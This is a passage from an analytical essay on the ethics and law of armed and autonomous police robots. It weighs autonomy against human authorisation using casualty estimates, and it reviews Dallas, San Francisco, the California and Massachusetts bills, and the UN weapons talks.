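Enemark adds that people can behave better than their rules tell them to. Soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy they were entitled to kill, and some have disobeyed orders for the sake of a greater good. A robot that only follows its rule will never do either. This is a loss when the person it kills would have harmed nobody else, such as a man who has barricaded himself in a garage. But sparing the gunman in the square could lead to the deaths of three other people.

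### Whether a robot can violate anyone's rights

Philosophers usually hold that one person's right not to be killed corresponds to other people's duty not to kill him. A robot has no duties, so if it shoots an innocent man and nobody could have foreseen this, it is hard to say who broke a duty to him, and therefore whether anyone violated his rights.

Few people would think it adequate to tell his family that his death was bad luck, like a lightning strike. Thomson allowed that something without moral understanding can violate a right. McMahan disagreed, arguing that a boulder or a tiger cannot be under any moral constraint. A legislature can avoid that dispute by placing the duty on the police, who owe the public care over any dangerous machine they release. This works for any robot that people build, test and send out knowing that it may err, but it would be less convincing for a machine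 that had developed its own aims.

A stranger difficulty arises if some acts are wrong mainly because of the attitude of the person who does them. Suppose it is wrong to push a bystander into the line of fire because whoever pushes her treats her as an object. A robot has no attitude to anyone, so the same push by a robot might seem permissible. Police could then avoid a moral rule by handing the act to a machine. The draft prohibitions already block this by restricting where the robot directs force.

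Rules for robots may also need to be stricter than rules for people. The law sometimes makes allowances for officers who plead terror or confusion after shooting the wrong person. Heyns noted that the people who judge soldiers are usually other soldiers, who tend to sympathise with them. He thought that holding weapons to the standard of the average soldier would wrongly extend this leniency to machines.

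Investigators would need to know what a shot was for. If the robot's bullet killed both the gunman and a woman beside him, her death might be a side effect, or the software might have classed her as a second attacker. The pictures alone may not reveal which. A drafter could deal with records and responsibility together:

Before the police send out an armed robot, they must name the officials responsible for testing, deploying and monitoring it. Each official must understand the robot's limits and have the power to stop its use. The robot must record the evidence and the rule behind every shot. The state must compensate anyone the robot wrongly injures, and the family of anyone it wrongly kills, whether or not an official is at fault.

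The requirement that officials have the power to stop the robot's use is meant to prevent scapegoating. An official who could only sign a form would not meet it. The last sentence separates compensation from blame, so a family could be compensated without waiting for a court to decide who had been careless.

### The case for letting the machine decide

A robot can react before a person has understood what is happening, and in the square each second may matter. It also has no fear or anger. Heyns opposed full autonomy but accepted that these qualities could save many lives. He called people's compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and thought commanders might have a duty to use technology that improved it.

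Consistency is another advantage. A robot applies the same standard at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, and colleagues cannot persuade it to hold a grudge. But its errors are also consistent. An officer's bad judgement affects the people she meets, whereas a flaw in a program could kill people in several cities before anyone noticed a pattern.

Delegation would also make the required level of certainty public. Officers already act on some level of certainty when they shoot, but few could put a figure on it, and it probably varies between officers. A parliament could debate whether to require 95% or 99% certainty before a robot kills, and inspectors could replay a thousand recorded incidents to see what the program would have done. A family that thought the figure too low could campaign to raise it.

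Enemark objects that advocates compare machines with people's poor record and ignore how much people could improve. If human conduct got worse, robots could get worse too and still meet that standard. He also warns that weapons that save lives in each incident could cause more deaths overall by making violence more frequent. He is writing about war, but a police force might similarly send an armed robot to a standoff where officers would have kept their distance and waited.

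### Rules as decisions made in advance

If people have already decided when the robot should shoot, perhaps the robot is only carrying out their decision. Wood (2026) defends this view of autonomous weapons in war, using the example of an office thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F and it runs the heating by itself, but the temperature is still that person's choice. The person's reason for choosing that temperature plays no part in how the thermostat works.

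Wood calls a machine used in this way "will-extending", in contrast to "will-offloading" systems, which take over the choice. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. Campaigners and diplomats at the UN weapons talks have argued for years about what meaningful human control requires. Wood thinks control over the policy loop can be enough for meaningful control, even if nobody can intervene once the weapon is in use.

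This depends on whether the people who deploy the weapon know its limits. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. A commander could keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving tractors. She could also restrict its range, its ammunition and how long it runs before it switches itself off. Wood assumes that she acts in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning during its mission.

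Heyns partly agreed. He wrote that a commander who sends a weapon where there are no civilians has made the decision about civilians herself. Police cannot do this in a crowd. They could limit the robot by arming it only after a confirmed shooting, giving it three rounds and disarming it after ten minutes, but they could not remove the bystanders.

The wording of the rule also affects what the robot has to judge. If it is instructed to shoot someone whom it has seen murder a person and who is still firing, it has to check facts that its makers had in mind. To minimise expected deaths, it has to predict how many people a stranger will kill, though no legislator has considered that stranger or the evidence for the prediction. The draft clauses on threats and evidence therefore fit Wood's idea of extending a human decision better than the weighing rule does.

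Another weakness of a decision made months earlier is that nobody can take it back at the last moment. Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons deprive people of the chance to revise a decision to kill. Enemark gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. The drone cannot leave a set area or exceed a set time, but its makers apparently did not design it to break off if people come near the radar. A police robot could have a rule for that, and another for a gunman who drops his weapon, but it could not hold back for a reason its makers had not foreseen.

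### Three arrangements in the square

To compare full autonomy, human supervision and human authorisation, suppose again that the attacker kills one person every ten seconds. At 95% confidence, each second of delay adds about 0.076 expected deaths.

The table shows expected innocent deaths. In the table, a supervisor has two seconds to object and an authorising officer has ten seconds to approve. It compares an ideal reviewer, who stops every mistaken shot and no correct ones, with one who approves everything. In the last two columns, the software is overconfident, and the robot reports 95% when the true chance is 50%.

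| Arrangement | True chance 95%, ideal reviewer | True chance 95%, approves everything | True chance 50%, ideal reviewer | True chance 50%, approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy (no reviewer) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Supervision, two seconds | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Authorisation, ten seconds | 1.43 | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Authorisation, nobody replies | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

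If the 95% figure is accurate, full autonomy leads to the fewest deaths. Even an ideal reviewer saves only 0.045 lives, fewer than are lost in one second of delay. A consequentialist who trusts the robot's figures therefore has no reason to ask for approval in the square.

If the true chance is only 50%, the reviewer matters much more. Ten seconds of ideal review is slightly better than autonomy, at 0.75 deaths against 0.80. But if the officer approves everything, authorisation is much worse than autonomy, because people die during the delay and the officer catches no mistakes. The best figure in those columns, 0.43, assumes a supervisor who can spot every error in two seconds, which no real person could do. The staff who cancelled the false gun alert at Kenwood High School took about two minutes, and the gunman in the square would have finished his attack by then.

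Enemark describes two ways reviewers come to trust a machine too much. With automation bias, they overestimate how reliable its information is. They may also be so overwhelmed by a fast and confusing situation that they feel they have no choice but to accept what the machine proposes. He gives no measurements, but the officer in the square is clearly under pressure to accept. She has ten seconds, the robot has usually been right before, and if she refuses and is wrong, everyone will know that she let people die.

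Police could reduce the problem by showing the officer the video before the robot's conclusion, or by testing her with staged proposals that she ought to reject. Airport security systems already insert fake pictures of weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. Enemark suggests slowing the machine down so that people can keep up. In the square, this would help only if the extra checking saved more lives than were lost because of the delay.

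Miller discusses a military case much like the square. One attacker is close to civilians, and a person could physically override the weapon but has no time to make an informed judgement. The machine is probably wrong about its target, but if it is right and does not fire, a great many innocent people will die. Miller calls this a moral dilemma and thinks the answer could vary between military settings. The weighing rule would resolve it by multiplying the chance that the machine is right by the number of lives at stake. A rule against firing when the target is too likely to be innocent would forbid the shot.

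The hardware matters as well, because a robot that could work under any of the three arrangements might need only a change of setting to go from authorisation to autonomy. A commander would be most tempted to make that change during an emergency. Enemark argues that human control means less when people can give it away so easily. A legislature that wanted authorisation could require a weapon that physically cannot fire without an approval signal. However, an attacker could then disable the weapon by jamming the signal, which would leave the police in the situation described in the bottom row of the table.

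An officer's authorisation meets the dignity objection to autonomy only if she has the time and information she needs to refuse. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, she has considered the targeted person's life no more than the robot has.

### If the robot never made a mistake

Suppose the robot always knows who the attacker is, never misses and never hits a bystander. Unless it shoots the attacker, he will kill three people in the square. A reviewer would have no mistakes to catch, and nobody would have to answer for a mistaken killing. Officials would still have to answer for the rule itself, because the robot would carry out an unjust order just as precisely.

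The objections about dignity and right reasons would remain, but a consequentialist would give them weight only if ignoring them had bad effects, such as making police more willing to kill once no officer had to do it. Those effects might justify a general ban, but in the square they would have to outweigh three deaths.

Deontologists could disagree. If dignity is absolute, as it is in German constitutional law, and if a machine's decision to kill always violates it, the robot must let the three people die. That is hard to accept, because the gunman, unlike his victims, can save himself by stopping. A threshold deontologist could say instead that a machine's decision to kill him wrongs him, but much less than killing an innocent person would wrong that person, so saving one or two lives is enough to justify it. The police could then leave the decision to the robot only when nobody had time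 to understand what they were approving, though Heyns rejected even that exception.

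## Choosing the public rule: ban, human authorisation or autonomy

Public bodies have so far argued mainly about remote-controlled armed robots. Stanley (2016), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, called force by fully autonomous police robots "an entirely separate issue". But some legislators have since defined robots broadly enough to cover both kinds, so a rule prompted by a bomb on a remote-controlled robot may also apply to autonomous ones.

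### Dallas, 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a former Army reservist, shot at police officers at the end of a protest march in central Dallas, killing five of them and wounding nine other people. He then retreated into a college building, where police cornered him. Negotiators talked to him for about two hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs, though police later found none.

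The police chief, David Brown, asked for a plan to end the standoff and approved the one his officers suggested. They fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to Johnson and set off the explosive, which killed him. A grand jury later declined to charge any officer.

Brown said that "other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger", according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024), an analysis of a bill on armed robots. That is a good reason not to storm the building but a weaker reason not to wait, since officers could stay out of Johnson's line of fire. The police had time to build a bomb, so they probably also had time to load the robot with an irritant, as Albuquerque police had done two years earlier. But an irritant may not stop a man with a rifle, and if Johnson really had planted bombs,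 people elsewhere could have died while the police waited. Stanley thought that such a killing might be justified in an extraordinary situation, but noted that the precise details were still unknown five months later.

Brown had to improvise, and in effect he weighed lives. If an attacker's death is given no weight, even a small reduction in the danger to officers favours using the bomb. Under the clause drafted earlier, which requires that the person will kill within seconds, the police would have found the bomb harder to justify. In the square, nobody could use a bomb because the blast would kill the people around the gunman.

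The philosopher Ryan Jenkins, interviewed for Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022), was less worried by the Dallas killing than by the prospect of a city adopting a general policy that allowed such killings regularly, which one city did six years after Dallas.

### San Francisco, 2022

A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use. San Francisco's police had robots on their list, so the city needed a policy for them. The draft policy allowed police to kill with a robot only when the risk to life is "imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

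Read literally, the clause makes little sense, because a risk cannot outweigh an option. The drafters may have meant a necessity rule, under which police could use the robot only if nothing milder would work. But an officer could also read it as a weighing rule that permits the robot whenever the danger seems serious enough, even if a negotiator might still succeed. The clause combines a minimum level of threat with a vague comparison. It prohibits nothing outright, so police could have complied with it even if they used an explosive that killed a hostage along with her captor.

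EFF objected more to the preceding sentence, which let police bring robots when making "criminal apprehensions" or executing warrants. Police could therefore have brought an armed robot to every arrest, even if they could use it to kill only in an emergency.

On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. The supervisors had added conditions requiring officers first to try alternatives or conclude that these would fail, and allowing only a few senior officers to authorise a killing. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, described the result as permission to use explosives in extreme situations when no alternative was available. The approved rule was much clearer than the original clause.

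A week later, after a public backlash, the supervisors reversed their decision and barred police, at least temporarily, from using robots for deadly force. Oakland's police had already dropped a plan for robots armed with shotguns within a week of proposing it. No robot had killed anyone in either city in the meantime, so the reversals provide evidence about public trust but little about how many people the policies would have killed or saved.

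### A temporary ban

In March 2021, two New York City council members proposed a bill that would have banned the city's police from using or threatening to use armed robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) describes the bill and recommends it as a model for other places.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed a moratorium instead. Police could not arm a robot for use against people, use a robot in a way reasonably likely to injure or kill somebody, or physically threaten anyone with one. It also covers less-lethal force. Under a separate rule, a robot should not deliberately touch people or block their way without consent, except during a rescue or to keep them away from a hazard.

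A temporary ban would be as strict as an absolute prohibition while it lasted, but the reasons for it are consequentialist. The Policing Project argues that police face too little oversight and liability to be trusted with such weapons now, and that nobody has studied the effects well enough. A task force could examine the available machines, set standards for safety and accuracy, and consult the communities where police would be most likely to use them. It could also propose removing legal immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that injures people.

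The proposal leaves the task force to decide what evidence is enough to end the moratorium. A legislature should specify some of that evidence in advance, for instance by requiring the staged trials with officers and robots described earlier. Otherwise a moratorium could become permanent through neglect, or end because a new council is keener on the technology.

The Policing Project also gives supporters of armed robots a reason to accept regulation. If one department's experiment injures someone, the public may turn against all police robots, including those that search collapsed buildings.

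### California's veto

In California, Assemblymember Akilah Weber's bill AB 2681 would have made it illegal to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate an armed robot, with fines of $1,000 to $5,000. Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, sponsored the bill. In 2022, it and other manufacturers had pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The company also had a commercial interest, because people who associate its robots with guns may not want them in their workplaces.

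The version of the bill that the California Senate Committee on Public Safety analysed in June 2024 counted stun guns and irritants as weapons. It would still have let government officials use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when there was an imminent, deadly threat to human life. They could have blown open a door to reach a hostage, but the committee noted that they could not have repeated what the Dallas police did.

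The property exception should also require that the blast is not expected to injure anyone. Otherwise, if a gunman stood behind a thin wall, police could say that they had aimed at the wall.

Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He supported some restrictions on armed robots but wrote that police sometimes use remote-controlled ones "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed, barricaded suspects, as Putman reported in *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. The Albuquerque motel standoff is an example of the use he wanted to protect.

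Newsom's reason is a serious objection to banning every weapon on robots, since the alternative to a robot with an irritant may be officers with rifles, but it does not support letting robots kill. The legislature could have met his objection by exempting less-lethal force against a barricaded suspect while keeping the ban on lethal force.

The next bill, SB 93, gave police far more latitude. Weber, by then State Senator Weber Pierson, introduced it in 2025. As amended, it exempted any federal, state or local employee acting within the scope of the job, so it would have restricted civilians but not police. It failed in February 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 93* (2026).

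### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts came closer to binding its police when its House of Representatives passed H.5444 by 155 votes to one on 20 May 2026. The bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), defines a robotic device as one that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands or responds to sensor data. This covers both remote-controlled and autonomous machines.

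Anyone who knowingly made, sold, possessed or operated an armed robot would face 18 months to five years in custody. A separate offence would cover using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. It would expressly apply to people acting with official authority.

The ban does not apply to the US military or the state's National Guard. The attorney general could also grant waivers to defence companies, some researchers, and educational or entertainment projects. Police could use an armed robot to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related training. They would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need one to enter.

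Some summaries made the exception sound much wider. Representative Michael Day, who helped redraft the bill, said in a statement that police could use armed robots "to respond to imminent threats", according to Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill* (2026). Someone who read only this might think that police could shoot the gunman in the square. The bill itself permits police to destroy property in response to such a threat, but does not mention force against people.

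The bill also appears to contain a numbering mistake. Clause (iii) of the police exception allows training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself and leaves out bomb disposal, which is in clause (i). People could probably work out what the drafters meant, but the engineer of an autonomous robot would have to notice the mistake before turning the law into code.

H.5444 went to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May, the last step listed in LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). But the Senate added similar wording to a large economic development bill, which it passed on 23 July. The Senate's announcement, reproduced in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), mentions an exception that lets police destroy or defuse bombs if they have a warrant.

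The two chambers had passed different versions of the economic bill, so it went to a committee of negotiators from both. They had not finished when the usual deadline passed on 31 July, but under a new rule, bills already in negotiation could remain pending into December, as NEPM's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) explained. The robotics clause does not appear to have become law by early December, and the negotiators could still remove it. The Senate had approved a similar clause in another economic bill in 2024, and two years later legislators were still trying to enact one.

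The table compares what each rule would allow police to do with an armed robot.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Less-lethal force | What police could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's first policy | Threat threshold with a weighing clause | Not restricted by the deadly-force clause | Kill in an emergency |
| San Francisco after the reversal | Prohibition on deadly force | Not covered | Use less-lethal force |
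| Policing Project | Temporary prohibition | Covered | Nothing against people |
| AB 2681 | Prohibition with exceptions | Covered | Dispose of explosives, or destroy property to protect life |
| SB 93 | Prohibition for civilians | Covered | Anything other laws allow |
| H.5444 | Prohibition with exceptions | Covered | Dispose of explosives, or destroy property to protect life |

None of these rules sets a number of lives that would justify killing a bystander. Only San Francisco's first policy includes any weighing, and its wording gives an officer no way to do it.

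### Companies and campaigners in 2026

While legislators debated, some companies became more willing to arm their machines or let customers do so. Skydio supplies drones to many American police departments. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from putting weapons on its drones, and that it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to impose such restrictions.

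Bry was talking about the military, and his remarks do not show that Skydio plans to arm police drones. EFF concluded, more modestly, that whether American police arm drones depends more on companies' own ethics than on laws, and this is hard to dispute. Bry's change of mind shows how quickly a company's ethical commitment can disappear.

Rules that apply only to the police would not cover the school drones from Campus Guardian Angel, because a private company runs them. San Francisco's policy, for example, would not reach a similar scheme there. H.5444 covers "any person", and an irritant spray would clearly count as a weapon under it. A drone that crashes into an attacker is a harder case, because the bill bans robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon" and the drone itself does the damage. Axon, a large police supplier, had earlier paused work on stun drones for schools after a backlash,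 but the pause was voluntary and did not bind other firms.

In June EFF asked lawmakers to go further than San Francisco with a rule that covers both drones and ground robots, forbids all bodily harm, including by less-lethal force, and stops cities and states from buying armed machines. The purchasing ban matters because a department that already owns an armed robot needs only a policy change to use it.

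On 30 November EFF followed this with four requirements for a state or local bill. In introducing them, Guariglia linked police robots to that month's UN talks on autonomous weapons and wrote that many Americans were realising that no laws protected them from armed police robots. This is slightly overstated, because San Francisco has its ban, California police need local approval for armed vehicles, and, as Stanley noted, the US Constitution limits lethal force whatever the weapon, though none of these is a general law against arming a police robot.

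### The UN talks

The UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this agreement.

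Even a strong agreement might not have covered the police. The conference took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Article 1 limits the convention to armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for the countries that accept it, but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. The convention therefore does not cover the police response to a gunman in a city square, or nearly all other police work.

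The amendment lets countries give a new protocol a different scope, so they could include policing in an accord by 2028 if they all agreed. Until then, police must follow human rights law, including the UN standards on firearms and assemblies, and the laws their own legislatures pass. If a city council waits for the Geneva negotiations, the resulting treaty may not apply to its police.

### A total ban or an emergency exception

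Supporters of an exception usually have a case like Dallas or the square in mind. San Francisco's police chief accepted that his officers had never needed to kill with a robot, but said, "we need the option to be able to save lives". Stanley had already argued that such cases are easy to imagine but likely to be rare. When the Policing Project wrote its proposal, American police had not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas.

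The fact that a weapon would rarely be useful is not enough to justify banning it. Fire extinguishers are rarely useful either, but they do little harm while they hang on a wall. Whether to ban the weapon depends on what else happens once police have it.

Campaigners expect police to use armed robots more and more widely. One expert in the California committee's analysis observed that police powers and technologies "tend to be used in many more situations" than first intended. Recent evidence comes from San Francisco, where police began flying unarmed drones regularly in 2024 and have since expanded their use beyond what their written policy covers, according to *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026). Stanley expected overuse to be worse with less-lethal weapons, because officers think less is at stake.

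There is some evidence against this prediction. The criminologist Michael White told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police body cameras with facial recognition and special explosives for ending standoffs, but that departments had not wanted them. Killings by robot did not become common in the decade after Dallas. A killing also attracts far more scrutiny than a surveillance flight, so experience with unarmed drones may make the risk seem greater than it is.

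The square example shows roughly how much harm wider use of the exception could do. Firing there saves 2.14 lives on average. If the exception also led robots to shoot people who turned out to be harmless, each of those shots would kill an average of 0.9 innocent people (0.8 for the target and 0.1 for bystanders). Three such shots for every genuine case like the square would kill more people than the exception saved. The comparison should exclude people whom officers would have shot anyway, and nobody has the data to predict how many mistaken shots there would be for each genuine case.

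A more basic difficulty is that a robot can help in the square only if it is already there. If the gunman kills one person every ten seconds, he will have killed all three within half a minute. Even if the exception were narrow on paper, police would have to keep armed robots in squares and stations every day to save those three people, and commuters would walk past the robots on their way to work.

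In a long standoff, police can keep the robot locked away until they need it. They also have time to negotiate, try an irritant and have a person decide, so there is little reason for autonomy. An exception that stays narrow in practice therefore suits remote control or human authorisation much better than a robot acting alone.

Some attacks fall between these extremes. If a gunman keeps shooting for ten minutes, an armed drone from a nearby rooftop might reach him in two. An operator could watch through its camera on the way and decide whether to fire when it arrived. Such attacks make the strongest case for an emergency exception. Hundreds of American departments are already getting regulatory approval to fly unarmed drones to emergencies. But an exception would require departments to keep armed drones ready at all hours, which could lead to wider use.

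Public trust is a reason both for and against a ban. In San Francisco and Oakland, many people opposed armed police robots strongly enough to make politicians back down within days. People who fear a robot may avoid it or refuse to cooperate with the officers who bring it. But the experiments on the runaway mine train suggest that people may also blame a robot for doing nothing, so a council that bans armed robots should expect public anger after a massacre that one might have stopped.

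At that meeting somebody would speak for the person who died because the robot was unarmed. It is not enough to tell her family that such cases are rare. With the numbers from the square, a ban results in 2.14 more deaths than autonomy, and 1.42 more than authorisation by an ideal officer who takes ten seconds.

A deontologist could say that the council did not kill her, and that the state may protect people only by permissible means, as the German judges held in the hijacking case. This is convincing if using the robot would wrong someone. But on most views shooting the real gunman wrongs nobody, though a defender of the dignity argument would say it wrongs him if the machine decides alone.

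A rule consequentialist would answer that she belongs to one of two groups of victims. The other group is people whom armed robots would kill by mistake, and their families could also come to a meeting. Nobody can name the members of either group when the council votes, so the council has to estimate which is larger. At present it could only guess, which favours a moratorium over a permanent ban. Under a moratorium, the police lose an option they have hardly ever used, and researchers can find out how often robots make mistakes.

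Under a ban, the robot could still warn the crowd, film the gunman and guide officers to him. Bomb squads would also keep their robots and explosives, so a police chief could still improvise as in Dallas, break the law and argue in court that he had no choice. Under H.5444 he would risk at least 18 months in custody, which would discourage weak excuses but might also stop him when most people would want him to act. An autonomous robot could not break its rule and then defend that choice in court.

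### Questions to ask of a draft policy

A reviewer of a draft policy can start with who authorises force. San Francisco's first policy left this decision to a few senior officers, which is sensible in a standoff of several hours. In an attack lasting 30 seconds, nobody would reach them in time, and a department might then let a junior officer or the software decide. The policy should specify what happens if none of them answers. It should also state whether a robot that acts on sensor data may ever use force without approval, because a clause written for remote control may not mention autonomy.

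The next question is what the policy forbids outright. A good test is to ask whether it would let a robot use lethal force against a hostage, a surrendering gunman or a man who is only running away. If the answer in all three cases depends on an officer's view of what "outweighs" what, the policy contains no absolute prohibition. A prohibition should cover what a robot does as well as what it carries, and it should extend to security companies if the legislature wants them held to the same limits as the police.

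The policy needs to state whether robots may use less-lethal force. If it doesn't, police may assume that stun devices and irritants are allowed, including in riots, where they are hard to aim. If it bans them completely, officers may have to confront a barricaded gunman themselves, with rifles. One compromise would let an operator decide whether a robot uses an irritant against an armed person who is alone in a building, but ban all robotic weapons in crowds.

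H.5444 is a useful but incomplete model for records. Police would have to file quarterly reports listing each use of an armed robot, with the time, target, purpose, legal reason and any warrant, and the state would publish the reports every year. The bill does not require police to report who authorised the use, whether anyone was hurt or what the robot's sensors recorded. For an autonomous robot, inspectors would also need the software version, its estimate of how likely the person was to be an attacker, and the occasions when it assessed whether to fire but did not. Without those records, they could not check whether about 95% of the people it rated 95% likely to be attackers actually were.

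The last question is who reviews the records and what powers the reviewer has. A police department that investigates its own robot has a reason to conclude that the robot worked properly. H.5444 would let anyone harmed by a violation sue and recover legal costs, which gives outsiders some power, but only after the harm is done. A legislature could add an independent inspector with access to the raw recordings and the authority to take every robot running the same software out of service after one unexplained shot.
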